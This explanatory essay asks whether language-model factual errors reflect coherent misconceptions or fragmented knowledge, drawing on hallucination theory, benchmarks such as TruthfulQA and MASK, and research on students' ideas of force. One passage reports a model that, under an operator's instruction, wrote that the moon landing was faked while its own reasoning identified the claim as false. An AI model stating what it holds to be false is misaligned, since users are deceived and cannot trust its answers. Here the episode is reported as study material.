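# Are Language Model Factual Errors Coherent Misconceptions or Fragmented Knowledge?

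## What the question asks and how language models come to state falsehoods

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use such models to answer questions, write and hold conversations. The models answer most everyday factual questions correctly, but they also state falsehoods, usually as fluently as they state facts. Researchers call the plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

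A false answer may come from a coherent misconception, which is a false idea that a speaker applies across many situations and connects to other ideas that support it or follow from it. Or it may come from fragments, which are small pieces of knowledge that particular cues trigger and that have no fixed relation to one another. A speaker who relies on fragments can get a question wrong and then answer it correctly when it is reworded, because the new wording triggers a different piece. Researchers on learning have argued for about forty years over which description fits students' ideas about force and motion, and the same dispute arises for language models. The answer affects how to correct the errors, because fixing a connected set of false ideas requires different work from fixing many unrelated mistakes. An ordinary test does not show which kind of error a model is making.

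### How a model learns from text

Training has two stages. In pretraining, a developer feeds the model passages of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the words that really follow. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model from the company Anthropic, the passages came from public web pages, public and private datasets and text that other models had generated, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The product of this stage is a base model, which assigns a probability to any stretch of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that pretraining makes as small as possible as

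L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)]

Here x is a passage from the training text, p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it, and E is the average over passages. Each passage adds its own term to the loss, and no term compares one passage with another. Suppose a web page explains that the force of the throw carries a ball upward, and a textbook states Newton's first law. The model lowers its loss by giving each text a high probability in the contexts where that kind of text occurs, and the loss does not penalize the contradiction between them.

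Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers, on ratings of its own answers by people or other models, and on tasks with checkable results. These signals apply to one answer or one conversation at a time. The standard procedure has no step that compares a model's answers to different users and penalises mismatches, though developers could add one. Kalai and colleagues note that researchers already use disagreement between a model's answers to related questions to detect hallucinations.

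Agreement can still arise as a by-product, because one compact picture of a subject may predict many passages more efficiently than thousands of memorised sentences. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, describes language models as holding partial hypotheses about how components of the world work, alongside shallower statistical habits. The same article reports that Keyon Vafa of Harvard and coworkers trained a language model on New York taxi journeys. The model gave usable directions, but the street map the team reconstructed from its internal state contained flyovers and connections that do not exist. A user making ordinary requests might never have noticed these faults, but the model produced impossible routes once the prompt included closures and diversions.

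### Where false answers come from

Some falsehoods are common in the training text, and a model that predicts text well will reproduce them. Researchers call these imitative falsehoods, and the TruthfulQA benchmark consists of questions that tend to elicit them. Kalai and colleagues observe that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It has not removed them all. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots repeated false claims then circulating online, both before and after the charity had written about them. But a chatbot with web access can pick up a claim while answering, so these cases do not prove that the model learned the falsehood in training.

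Other errors are guesses about facts that the model had little chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

A model may also fail to use a fact that it has. Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University traced how models answer questions such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is. Communications of the ACM reports that the models readily found Stevie Wonder, but the name sometimes reached the network's later layers too late for the second step, finding his mother, so the final answer was wrong. Hadas Orgad and colleagues at the Technion used a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect some property from a model's internal activations, and could pick out correct answers in cases where the model lacked confidence. Both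 studies date from 2024, and models that write out intermediate steps before answering now avoid many two-step failures.

Finally, a model may in effect answer a different question from the one it was asked. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models receive words in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so they have no direct access to the individual letters. A related model that spelled the word out first gave the correct answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues give a different kind of example. Certain models wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text. Presumably they answer the everyday question about feathers and lead, which doesn't specify equal weights.

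Common falsehoods are the most likely to produce coherent misconceptions in a language model, because people often repeat reasons for believing them. But a model may have learned the sentence that states a falsehood without learning any of the reasons.

### Why rare facts produce errors

For guessed facts there is a mathematical argument, and it shows that errors would appear even if every sentence in the training text were true. Kalai and colleagues start from a task that is easier than answering, namely sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements come from the (true) training text and half are random picks from the plausible errors. Any base model can do the sorting, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. They then prove that

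error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is the share of falsehoods in what the model generates, and |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their real share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if a gap remained, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss. So a well-calibrated model that cannot tell true statements from false ones of the same form will generate false ones.

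How often this happens depends on how much the training text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer and no pattern connects the answers. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

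where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. Take birthdays, a hundred million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%. The two middle terms come to about half a percentage point and one and a half points, so a calibrated base model must be wrong at least 18% of the time or thereabouts. The errors need not fall on the facts that appeared once. Their share matters because of an old estimate of Alan Turing's: the fraction of a sample that appears only once approximates the probability of meeting something the sample missed altogether. The bound is also nearly tight, since the same theorem supplies a calibrated model whose error rate is no more than slightly above sr.

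An earlier version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, so it does not rule out that more data would eventually fix the problem. *Innovation* (2026) argues on different grounds that a model that gives some probability to statements it has not seen must hallucinate at a comparable rate, however long the text.

Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never errs, though it is a badly calibrated model of language. Post-training could make assistants more willing to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the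 question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. At t = 0.9, a model would lose nine points for a mistake, so guessing would raise its expected score only if it were more than 90% sure.

The theorem assumes that the facts it covers are independent of one another, which limits what it can contribute to the dispute over coherence. Almost nothing follows from a wrong birthday, and the three different dates suggest that there was no settled error. In mechanics, a few laws connect all the answers, so a mistake could have a structure, but the bound does not show whether it does.

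### How often leading models are wrong

AA-Omniscience, a current test from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, has models answer questions on law, health, software engineering and other fields from memory, without web search. Models may decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version released in October 2026, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, is more accurate on the test than Astra.

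This rate excludes the questions that a model gets right, so it does not mean that more than half of all answers are false. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the rest instead of declining to answer. The model therefore answered about 24% of all questions incorrectly. The questions are deliberately hard, so error rates in everyday use should be lower.

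The rate also depends heavily on how willing a model is to guess. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% on the same test in the autumn. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and that its net score was about the same.

This kind of score cannot distinguish misconceptions from fragmented knowledge because it treats each question separately. Asking the same questions repeatedly gives more evidence. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and rated, among other things, whether the answers stayed materially the same. Many answers were accurate throughout, but the charity also found some that were outdated and a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent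 answer altogether.

### Two tests of coherence

Consistency is only part of coherence. The work on students supplies two properties that need separate tests.

Contextuality is the range of situations in which a speaker applies an idea, and how stable and principled the limits of that range are. For example, an idea that the speaker applies to everything a person throws, and only to those things, has a narrow range with a principled limit. If the speaker stops applying it when "tosses" replaces "throws", the limit is arbitrary, because it depends on the wording.

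Relational structure is how the ideas in a body of knowledge are connected. One idea may imply, explain or rule out another. Ideas may also merely resemble each other, which is a much weaker connection.

An error can pass one test and fail the other. A model might state, in every wording and language, that the colour red enrages bulls, and also state, whenever anyone asks, that cattle can hardly tell red from green. This error has a wide and stable range, but the model has not connected it with the fact that undermines it. Another model might give a false but well-argued account of a ball in flight, with each step following from the one before, and give the correct Newtonian account of everything else that moves. This error has a tight structure but hardly any range. A coherent misconception in the full sense needs both range and structure, so a study that measures only one cannot show that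 an error is a coherent misconception.

### The case of the thrown ball

Suppose someone asks a model why a ball keeps rising after it leaves the hand, and the model answers that the hand's force stays in the ball. This is false, because the hand exerts no force on the ball once it is released. The ball keeps rising because it already has an upward speed, which gravity and, to a lesser extent, air resistance reduce.

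We cannot tell from the sentence alone why the model produced it. The model may have learned a popular account of throwing. It may have learned Newton's first law but failed to apply it. Or it may have used "force" in the everyday sense, which also covers speed and momentum, in which case the error is closer to a misreading than to bad physics.

Follow-up questions can distinguish between the possibilities. If the model has a coherent misconception, its answers to other questions should also rely on the stored force. On that view, the force runs down as the ball climbs and exactly balances gravity at the top, but in fact gravity still acts in full there and nothing opposes it. A puck sliding on perfectly frictionless ice would likewise slow down as its stored force ran out, but by Newton's first law it keeps its speed.

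| Follow-up | If the error is a coherent misconception | If the error comes from fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded question: "List every force on a ball that is moving upward after release" | The model lists the hand's force again | The answer shifts with the cues; "list every force" may call up the textbook answer, gravity alone |
| Related problem: a puck after a push, on frictionless ice | The puck slows as its stored force runs out | The model may get the puck right and the ball wrong, with no principle dividing the two |
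| Request for consequences: what happens to the force on the way up? | The force dwindles and balances gravity at the top; the consequences fit together | The consequences come from whatever the question calls up, and some contradict the first answer |
| Correction: the hand's force ends at release | The model resists, or gives way and changes its answers about the puck as well | The answer about the ball changes and the answer about the puck stays as it was |

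Any such test needs two precautions. First, a model can give different answers to the same words, as the three birthdays show, so a change after rewording counts as evidence only if it exceeds the change that repetition produces. Second, the follow-up questions should go in separate conversations, because a model that can see its earlier answer may work out consequences from it, and the result will look like an existing misconception even if there was none.

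The table also leaves out the possibility that a model is insincere. It may consistently state a falsehood because the situation seems to call for it, while its other behaviour reflects the truth. Describing such a case requires a word for what the model holds true, as distinct from what it states, and researchers commonly use "belief". Under an operational definition, which implies nothing about consciousness, a model believes a claim if it has an internal state that predicts what it states and does across many different tasks. A single answer is therefore only weak evidence of a belief. A model whose answers about the ball, the puck and the moment at the top all depend on the wording has no single belief about thrown objects, true or false.

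The MASK benchmark applies a simpler version of the same idea. The tester elicits the model's view of a claim, then applies pressure through the user's messages or the operator's instructions, and counts how often the model contradicts that view. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models. Under instruction, it wrote that the moon landing was faked while identifying the claim as false in its written reasoning. In Communications of the ACM, Levinstein asks whether it makes sense to say that ChatGPT thought a statement was true, or that it produced the statement because it seemed to be what the user wanted. He doubts that such questions have clear answers yet. The operational definition does not settle what these systems are, but it changes his question to which of the two descriptions better predicts the model's answer to the next, differently worded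 question.

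## How the dispute ran over students' ideas of force

The example of the thrown ball comes from research on physics teaching. From the 1970s on, researchers asked students to explain simple events in their own words, and many students who were taking physics courses gave answers that contradicted the physics. John Clement showed 34 first-year engineering students a drawing of a coin thrown straight up and asked them to draw the forces on it. Only 12% answered correctly, with gravity alone. Of the rest, 90% drew gravity and a second, upward force, which they described as the force of the throw or something similar. In two other groups, who took the same test after a mechanics course, 28% and 30% answered correctly. Ioannides and Vosniadou, in *The Changing Meanings of Force*, review this and similar results from New Zealand, England, France and Belgium.

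So many students made the same mistake that chance could not explain it. Researchers disagreed about what did.

### The case for coherence

In 1983 the psychologist Michael McCloskey proposed that students hold an "impetus theory", in which setting any object in motion, not just throwing a ball, gives it a stored force. This force, or impetus, runs down by itself or through outside influences. McCloskey noted that the idea closely resembles medieval physics. John Buridan, a fourteenth-century philosopher, held that a thrower gives a projectile an impetus that slowly dissipates. In *A History of Conceptual Change Research*, diSessa (2014) ranks McCloskey's studies as perhaps the most famous on misconceptions, although diSessa leads the opposing side. If McCloskey is right, students arrive in class with a theory that competes with Newton's mechanics, and the teacher has to persuade them to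 give it up.

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey made a similar case about biology. She argued that young children confuse being alive with being real and with having wishes, and only later come to understand life as the continued working of a body. For Carey, this change involves more than learning new facts. She drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who called two theories incommensurable when nobody can state the claims of one in the terms of the other. A child with the early concept of "alive" cannot yet express what a biologist means by the word. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin criticized Kuhn and regarded a science as a population of concepts with only local pockets of logical order. diSessa traces the dispute over students to that disagreement.

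Stella Vosniadou, a cognitive scientist in Athens, defends a more cautious version of the theory view. She argues that from infancy onward children build a "framework theory" of presuppositions, such as that unsupported things fall, that rest is natural while motion needs an explanation, and that force, heat and weight are properties of objects. Children develop more specific explanations within these limits. A child who assumes that unsupported things fall may decide that the earth is shaped like a pancake and that people live on top. When children are taught science at school, they usually absorb parts of it and keep the presuppositions. Vosniadou calls the resulting blends synthetic models.

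Ioannides and Vosniadou write that children's theories lack the systematic and abstract character of scientific ones, as well as their social and institutional side. Children do not know that they hold a theory, draw no explicit line between theory and evidence, and do not understand how a theory guides the testing of hypotheses. Vosniadou claims only that a few assumptions constrain what a child can believe about the physical world, so that the child's explanations fit together. An interviewer can test this claim, because it predicts that a child should answer many different questions about force consistently.

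### Knowledge in pieces

diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, describe the alternative, which diSessa had first proposed in 1988 under the name "knowledge in pieces". On this view, untaught physics consists mostly of hundreds or thousands of small explanatory ideas that people abstract from common experience. diSessa calls them phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. They are phenomenological because people seem to see them at work directly in everyday events. They are primitive because each comes to mind as a whole and because people feel no need to explain it further.

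One p-prim is that more effort produces a greater result. Another, which diSessa calls "overcoming", is that a stronger influence beats a weaker one. A third is "dying away", the expectation that motion, sound and similar effects fade by themselves. Each idea works in some situations but not in others, and nothing in the idea itself shows where it stops applying.

Features of the situation or the question activate a p-prim. If an object speeds up for no visible reason, people feel puzzled until they find something that is "working harder" on it. A p-prim can also fail to activate where it would help. Most beginners deny that a table pushes up on a book, although they accept that a compressed spring pushes back. David Brown and John Clement found that about twenty minutes of teaching could get students to see hard objects as slightly springy. The students then accepted the upward push and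 kept seeing the springiness afterwards. They already had the idea that springy things push back, but seeing a table had not activated it.

This also explains how separate pieces can produce regular errors. People acquire similar p-prims from shared experiences, such as pushing heavy furniture and watching rolling balls stop, and the same event tends to activate the same ones. When a coin is tossed upward, the throw suggests an effort with a result, the slowing suggests something dying away, the pause at the top suggests a balance, and the fall suggests that gravity has overcome whatever held the coin up. A student who reports these impressions in order will state the impetus theory. diSessa and colleagues therefore describe that theory as a combination of about half a dozen p-prims that mostly do not work together in other situations.

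The two views predict different results when a researcher changes the scene but not the physics. Michael Ranney asked people to draw the paths of a pendulum bob that comes loose in mid-swing and a trapeze artist who lets go in mid-swing. Only 20% drew matching paths, and even among those who called the two situations fundamentally similar, only 31% did. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people apply a single theory of motion wherever it fits. In a 1992 experiment by Tony Anderson and coworkers, students' predictions shifted as the researchers varied features such as mass and velocity, but their explanations were relatively consistent. A defender of coherence could argue that these students had a stable account and applied it badly.

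The two views also have different implications for teaching. If students' ideas are coherent, debate between a few rival theories makes sense. If they are fragments, a teacher can keep the useful ones and extend or restrict their use. For example, the "force" that students imagine inside a rising ball is close to what physicists call momentum.

### The Greek study

Ioannides and Vosniadou published the strongest evidence for coherence in 2002. They interviewed 105 pupils at one school in Thessaloniki: 15 in kindergarten and 30 each in the fourth, sixth and ninth grades. Each pupil answered 27 questions about drawings of stones and balloons lying on the ground, standing on top of a hill, falling, flying through the air after a throw, or staying put while somebody pushed them. The interviewer asked whether there was a force on the object, and why. Seven questions were comparisons, such as whether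 a falling stone had more force on it than a stone at rest.

The researchers sorted each pupil's answers to each group of questions into categories, then compared the pupil's whole pattern with the one expected from someone who used a single meaning of "force" throughout. They began with four meanings: something inside heavy objects, something that moving objects acquire, a push or pull, and gravity. No pupil used gravity alone and only one used push or pull alone, so the researchers added combinations of meanings that fitted more of the answers.

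| Meaning of "force" | When there is a force on an object | Pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | When it is big or heavy | 11 |
| Internal, affected by movement | When it is big or heavy, but less or none if it moves or could easily fall | 4 |
| Internal and acquired | When it is big or heavy, and more if it moves | 24 |
| Acquired | Only when it moves | 18 |
| Acquired, with push or pull | When it moves or someone pushes it | 15 |
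| Push or pull | Only when someone pushes it | 1 |
| Gravity and other forces | Gravity acts in some or all cases, with other forces as well | 20 |
| Mixed | No consistent rule | 12 |

By this count, 93 of the 105 pupils (88.6%) used one meaning consistently. The meanings changed with age. Kindergarten children mostly based their answers on size and weight, older children tied force to motion, and ninth-graders added gravity and pushes to what they already believed. Ioannides and Vosniadou concluded that even most of the youngest children had organised their experience into an explanatory framework, contrary to diSessa's view.

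The figure measures something narrower than coherence. The largest group, with 24 pupils, combined internal and acquired force, a combination that Ioannides and Vosniadou themselves consider inconsistent. An object's internal force is supposed to let it resist a push, so an object that someone has set in motion should not have any. They suggest that children drop the combination when they notice the problem. diSessa and colleagues doubt that the two ideas strictly conflict, but point out that if the ideas do conflict, the combination does not belong on a list of coherent meanings. A pupil could count as consistent by applying one rule to stones at rest and another to moving stones, even if the rules were unrelated. The study therefore tested the range of pupils' ideas (contextuality) but provided little evidence about the connections between them (relational structure).

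### The American replication

*Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (Clark, Menekse and colleagues, 2013) reports that Vosniadou encouraged diSessa to run a similar study in the United States. diSessa and colleagues interviewed 30 children: nine of preschool age, nine in elementary school, six in middle school and six in high school. They condensed the Greek questions into ten sets, each with two situations and a comparison, and alternated between asking about a "force" and asking about a "push or pull". They recorded whether the child saw a force, where it came from and which force was greater. They did not score the children's explanations because many were vague. An answer that fitted a meaning under the Greek rules should therefore also have fitted under theirs.

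For each child, the researchers counted the sets that failed to match each of the Greek meanings and assigned the child to the meaning with the fewest failures. Only 5 of the 30 children matched any meaning on all ten sets. The researchers then allowed up to two failures and excluded the preschoolers, since some of them seemed to be playing a game (one answer attributed forces to "little lobsters"). Under these criteria, 10 of the 21 school-age children matched a meaning. Nine of these ten matched "gravity and other forces", which required little more than mentioning gravity each time.

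The allowance is important because even a child with one fixed idea will sometimes slip. A child who slipped at random on one set in ten would have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of a perfect record and a 93% chance of at least eight matches. With one slip in five, the chance of at least eight matches would still be about 68%, well above the 48% that the researchers observed. The shortage of perfect records is therefore weak evidence for fragments, and the shortage of near-perfect ones is better evidence. If the Greek study required a match on all nine groups of questions, as diSessa and colleagues believe, one slip in ten would have left only about 39% of the pupils with a perfect record. Either the Greek children slipped unusually rarely, or the scoring rules did not count many of their slips.

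diSessa and colleagues had not expected so large a gap and looked for faults in their own design. Changing "force" to "push or pull" made little difference. When they compared answers about the same rock on the ground, 2 of the 21 school-age children switched between the two wordings, while 4 of the 21 changed their answer to an identical question later in the interview. Leaving out the extra comparison questions did not help either. They also checked whether the American children shared some other set of meanings, by treating each child's answers as a possible pattern and looking for other children who matched it. If everyone had held one of seven meanings, there should have been at least 55 matches between children. There were 11, where random answering would have produced about 0.02. The children's answers had some order, then, but fifteen to twenty different patterns would have been needed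 to describe thirty children.

The team then asked new questions, using real objects instead of drawings. They chose situations that a physicist would treat alike, or that the Greek meanings did not distinguish, and predicted from earlier work where the answers would differ.

A ball can move in a circle because a string holds it or because it runs inside a circular tube. The physics is the same, but 12 of 18 children said the forces were different. When two blocks leaned against each other, 13 of 19 children changed their answer about which block exerted a force, or the greater force, depending on which one was leaning. The two forces are equal. The eight children from the gravity group who answered showed seven different patterns.

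Asked about a bell that someone had just struck, about half of the school-age children said there was a force of vibration, a kind of force not on the Greek list. Most of them described it as travelling outward from the bell. The interviewers also asked which way a yo-yo on a table would roll if someone gently pulled its string. All six high school students said it would roll away from the pull, though they also said that a block moves the way someone pushes it. The yo-yo rolls toward the pull, as five of eight preschoolers said. diSessa's explanation is that older children know more about spinning things, so the round shape makes them think of spinning instead of moving.

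These results show that the Greek meanings leave out much of what children think about force, but they are weaker evidence against coherence itself. Two children in the gravity group can disagree with each other and each still be consistent. A child who distinguishes between being pulled by a string and being confined by a tube might have an orderly theory that includes a distinction physics lacks. diSessa and colleagues concede the general point, noting that ordinary thinking and physics each separate some cases that the other groups together. In everyday talk, for example, balance scales and a person's karma can both be "out of balance." A child whose answers changed with no rule behind the change would be evidence against a theory, but in the extension the researchers looked mainly for changes that followed a feature they had predicted.

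### Why the disagreement lasted

In discussions after 2004, Vosniadou and diSessa concentrated on two possible explanations for the gap between their results: the scoring rules and differences between the children they had interviewed. Gokhan Ozdemir and Douglas Clark then put the ten question sets to 32 pupils in Turkey and scored the interviews by both methods. The pupils' consistency was between the Greek and American levels, closer to the American. A study of 201 pupils in Mexico, China, the Philippines, Turkey and the United States again found that the choice of scoring method was unlikely to explain the gap. In their 2013 study, Clark and colleagues combined the results for the 78 Turkish pupils from both projects. Under either method, about 10% were fully consistent, and about 55% matched one meaning of force on at least eight of the ten sets.

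The scoring rules still affected the results for some groups. Of seven Turkish high school students who specialised in social science, one counted as consistent under the American rules and four under the Greek ones. The broad "gravity" category may also make older students look more consistent than they are, because it covers several ideas. But no choice of rules brought the Turkish results near the Greek ones, especially for young children. In Thessaloniki, 13 of 15 kindergarten children were fully consistent, while in Turkey only 27% of the preschoolers counted as consistent, even with two failures allowed.

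Language may account for part of this. The Greek word *dynamis* means strength and power as well as force, so a five-year-old who says there is *dynamis* in a big stone may be making a sensible remark about strength. The interviews would then have uncovered a stable word meaning rather than a theory of motion. Schooling probably also plays a part. Clark and colleagues found no significant difference between two Turkish cities that share a national curriculum, though earlier studies had found differences between American schools. But with 78 pupils, the study could have missed a small difference. Clark and colleagues recommend that future studies ask children where a stone will go and why, so that the result does not depend on how a child understands the word "force".

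The choice of situations had a larger effect than the scoring. Suppose an interviewer asks only about thrown objects. If the student has no theory, each question still activates the same p-prims (effort, dying away and overcoming), and each answer fits the impetus theory. A student who held the theory would give the same answers. Only questions about other situations, such as the trapeze artist or the struck bell, can distinguish the two students. A narrow set of questions can therefore make fragments look like a theory, and adding more questions of the same kind strengthens that impression. A test that asked a language model a hundred questions about thrown balls would have the same problem.

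A wider set of contexts brings the opposite risk, because a researcher can always find some detail that changes an answer. Some preschoolers, for example, said that the colour of a block affected the force on it. diSessa and colleagues recognise that there is no neutral way to count contexts, and that deciding whether two situations are the same requires a point of view.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a researcher has to describe before claiming to have found a concept. diSessa and colleagues list five things that a full account of someone's idea of force should cover:

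- when a force exists
- roughly how large it is
- what sort of thing it is, including where it is located and whether it can move
- how several forces combine
- what a force causes

The Greek questions dealt with the first and partly with the second, but students have to change their minds about all five to learn Newton's physics. For instance, some of the younger American children thought that if two people push a block at right angles with unequal strength, the block moves in the direction of the stronger push. Teachers need to correct this belief, so a description of the children's concept that omits it is incomplete, though a defender of framework theories could say that the framework leaves such details open.

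Vosniadou's position has since moved closer to diSessa's. Clark and colleagues quote a 2013 paper by Vosniadou and Irini Skopeliti that describes a framework theory as "a very skeletal structure that imposes only some general constraints", with room for explanations to vary by situation. diSessa's team never held that students' ideas are a jumble. Both camps now predict a mixture of stable and shifting answers, but they still disagree about which pieces of knowledge most influence the others and how stable patterns form and break up.

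### Chi's three kinds of error

The cognitive scientist Michelene Chi asked why some wrong ideas disappear as soon as a teacher contradicts them while others survive years of lessons. She answered that learners can be wrong at three levels.

A false belief is a single mistaken statement, such as that the heart puts oxygen into the blood. Chi predicts it is the easiest to correct, because a teacher can contradict it (the lungs do this) and the learner can see the conflict. A flawed mental model is a set of connected beliefs from which a learner consistently derives wrong answers. For example, some students think blood makes a single loop from the heart to the body and back, with no separate trip to the lungs. Correcting one belief may leave the model in place, but Chi expects enough corrections will usually transform it.

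In Chi's view, many students make a category mistake about force and heat by treating them as substances that an object can contain rather than as processes. She predicts that such errors are the hardest to correct, because the learner fits each correction into the wrong category. For example, a student who learns that a ball's force does not run out in flight may conclude that the ball keeps its force, and still think of force as something inside the ball. Chi therefore recommends teaching the right category first and then moving the concept into it.

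A flawed mental model is the closest of the three to a coherent misconception. All three assume that the learner has a settled wrong idea to correct, so none corresponds to a fragment. A student who gives the impetus answer about a coin and the right answer about a puck might only need to learn when each idea applies, as Brown and Clement's students did with the springy table. So an error's content alone is not enough to predict how hard the error will be to correct.

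Ioannides and Vosniadou agree with Chi that students put force into the wrong category, but they reject the idea that students switch categories suddenly. In their data, children moved from internal to acquired force and gradually added gravity and pushes, while still treating force as a property of objects. The American interviews raise a different problem for Chi's account. Five of the nine children in the gravity group also described a force of vibration in the struck bell, and some of the children who described such a force said that it left the bell and spread through the air. These children seem to have placed "force" in more than one category, depending on what the interviewer showed them.

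## The case that model errors are coherent misconceptions

Researchers began to suspect that students had a theory of force because so many of them made the same mistake. There are similar reasons to suspect that language models have misconceptions. They repeat falsehoods that many people believe, and a model that gets a question wrong will often give the same wrong answer every time, sometimes the same one that another company's model gives. Random guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday, would not produce these patterns. Some errors must therefore have a stable cause, which on the coherence view is a settled false idea connected to other ideas.

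### Falsehoods that people repeat

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to elicit imitative falsehoods, the errors that models copy from human text. Some people would answer these questions wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin et al. tried a first batch on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly and kept 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them. Because of this selection, TruthfulQA scores do not estimate how often a model is wrong in general.

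With the most helpful prompt, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A person with internet access answered 94% of a sample of 250 truthfully. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, although size normally helped. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 made a true but uninformative remark about mirrors, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

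Lin and colleagues explained that a larger model predicts human text better, including the mistakes in it. To check whether the form of the questions was instead confusing large models, they changed one to three words in each question so that it kept its form but no longer touched on a misconception. Larger models did better on these versions. Small models had an advantage because the scoring counted "No comment" as truthful, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid answering.

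The trend with size has since ended. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 note by the TruthfulQA team, reports that the most capable models now often scored highest and that the best one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. It attributes much of the improvement to post-training, though base models had also begun to improve with size. The note introduced a version with two options per question, because a test-taker could do well on the old one by avoiding options that paraphrased each other. TurnTrout (2025) had calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old version without seeing the questions. Nearly all models did better with two options, so they had probably not been using this trick.

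TruthfulQA is good evidence that models learn false statements from people, but weak evidence that their errors are coherent, because it tests each falsehood separately. GPT-3's answers also didn't fit a single outlook. They included the claims that the US government caused 9/11, that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics (which come from science fiction), and that a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire is to invite them in and stake them. Hardly anyone believes all three. A model would give all these answers if it continued each question in the style of the texts where such questions appear.

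### Errors that resemble students' errors

Wheeler and Scherr (2023), in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, tested the original ChatGPT on the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test that physics teachers use to detect misconceptions about motion. ChatGPT averaged 51%, below the 60% that researchers treat as the threshold for entering Newtonian physics. Its scores by concept ranged from 88% on Newton's third law to 19% on the second law, with 23% on describing motion. Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt extended the work to chemistry in *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*.

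Some of the errors were typical of students. In one question, a hockey puck slides across frictionless ice and is kicked at right angles to its path. ChatGPT added the two speeds like ordinary numbers, so speeds of 3 and 4 metres per second would give 7 instead of the correct 5. In another response about the same puck, it treated the momentary kick as a lasting force that bent the path into a curve. Nothing in the responses connects these two mistakes.

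Wheeler and colleagues also found that ChatGPT frequently gave the right principle and then misapplied it. For example, it answered that a rocket whose engine pushes at right angles to its original motion would travel in a circle at constant speed. This would be correct if the rocket were using its thrust to orbit a planet, and the researchers suggest that the model treated the question as one of that more familiar type. A student who holds the impetus theory, by contrast, reasons correctly from a wrong principle.

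A larger comparison, *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025), found that models' errors moderately resembled students' errors. It used 3,202 four-option questions from six subjects, with records of how students had answered. When the models were wrong, they chose the students' most common wrong option about 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the wrong options. When a model saw all the options and chose a letter, its probabilities for the wrong options correlated with the students' choices at about 0.28 to 0.37. The correlation fell to between 0.13 and 0.18 when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to each option's text by itself. This second measure also reflects how common the wording is, so it may understate the resemblance. Even so, the models seem to have favored the students' mistakes mainly when the options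 were listed together.

Even if a model made exactly the same errors as students, this would not show that its errors are coherent misconceptions. If diSessa is right, students' own errors come from fragmented knowledge.

### A physics test outside the training text

The Force Concept Inventory dates from 1992, and its questions and answers have long been online, so a model may have learned the test rather than the physics. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* by using a new 21-item test, the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, which had not appeared online when they collected their data in December 2025 and January 2026. The items are about how motion looks to different observers, such as someone on an accelerating train or in free fall.

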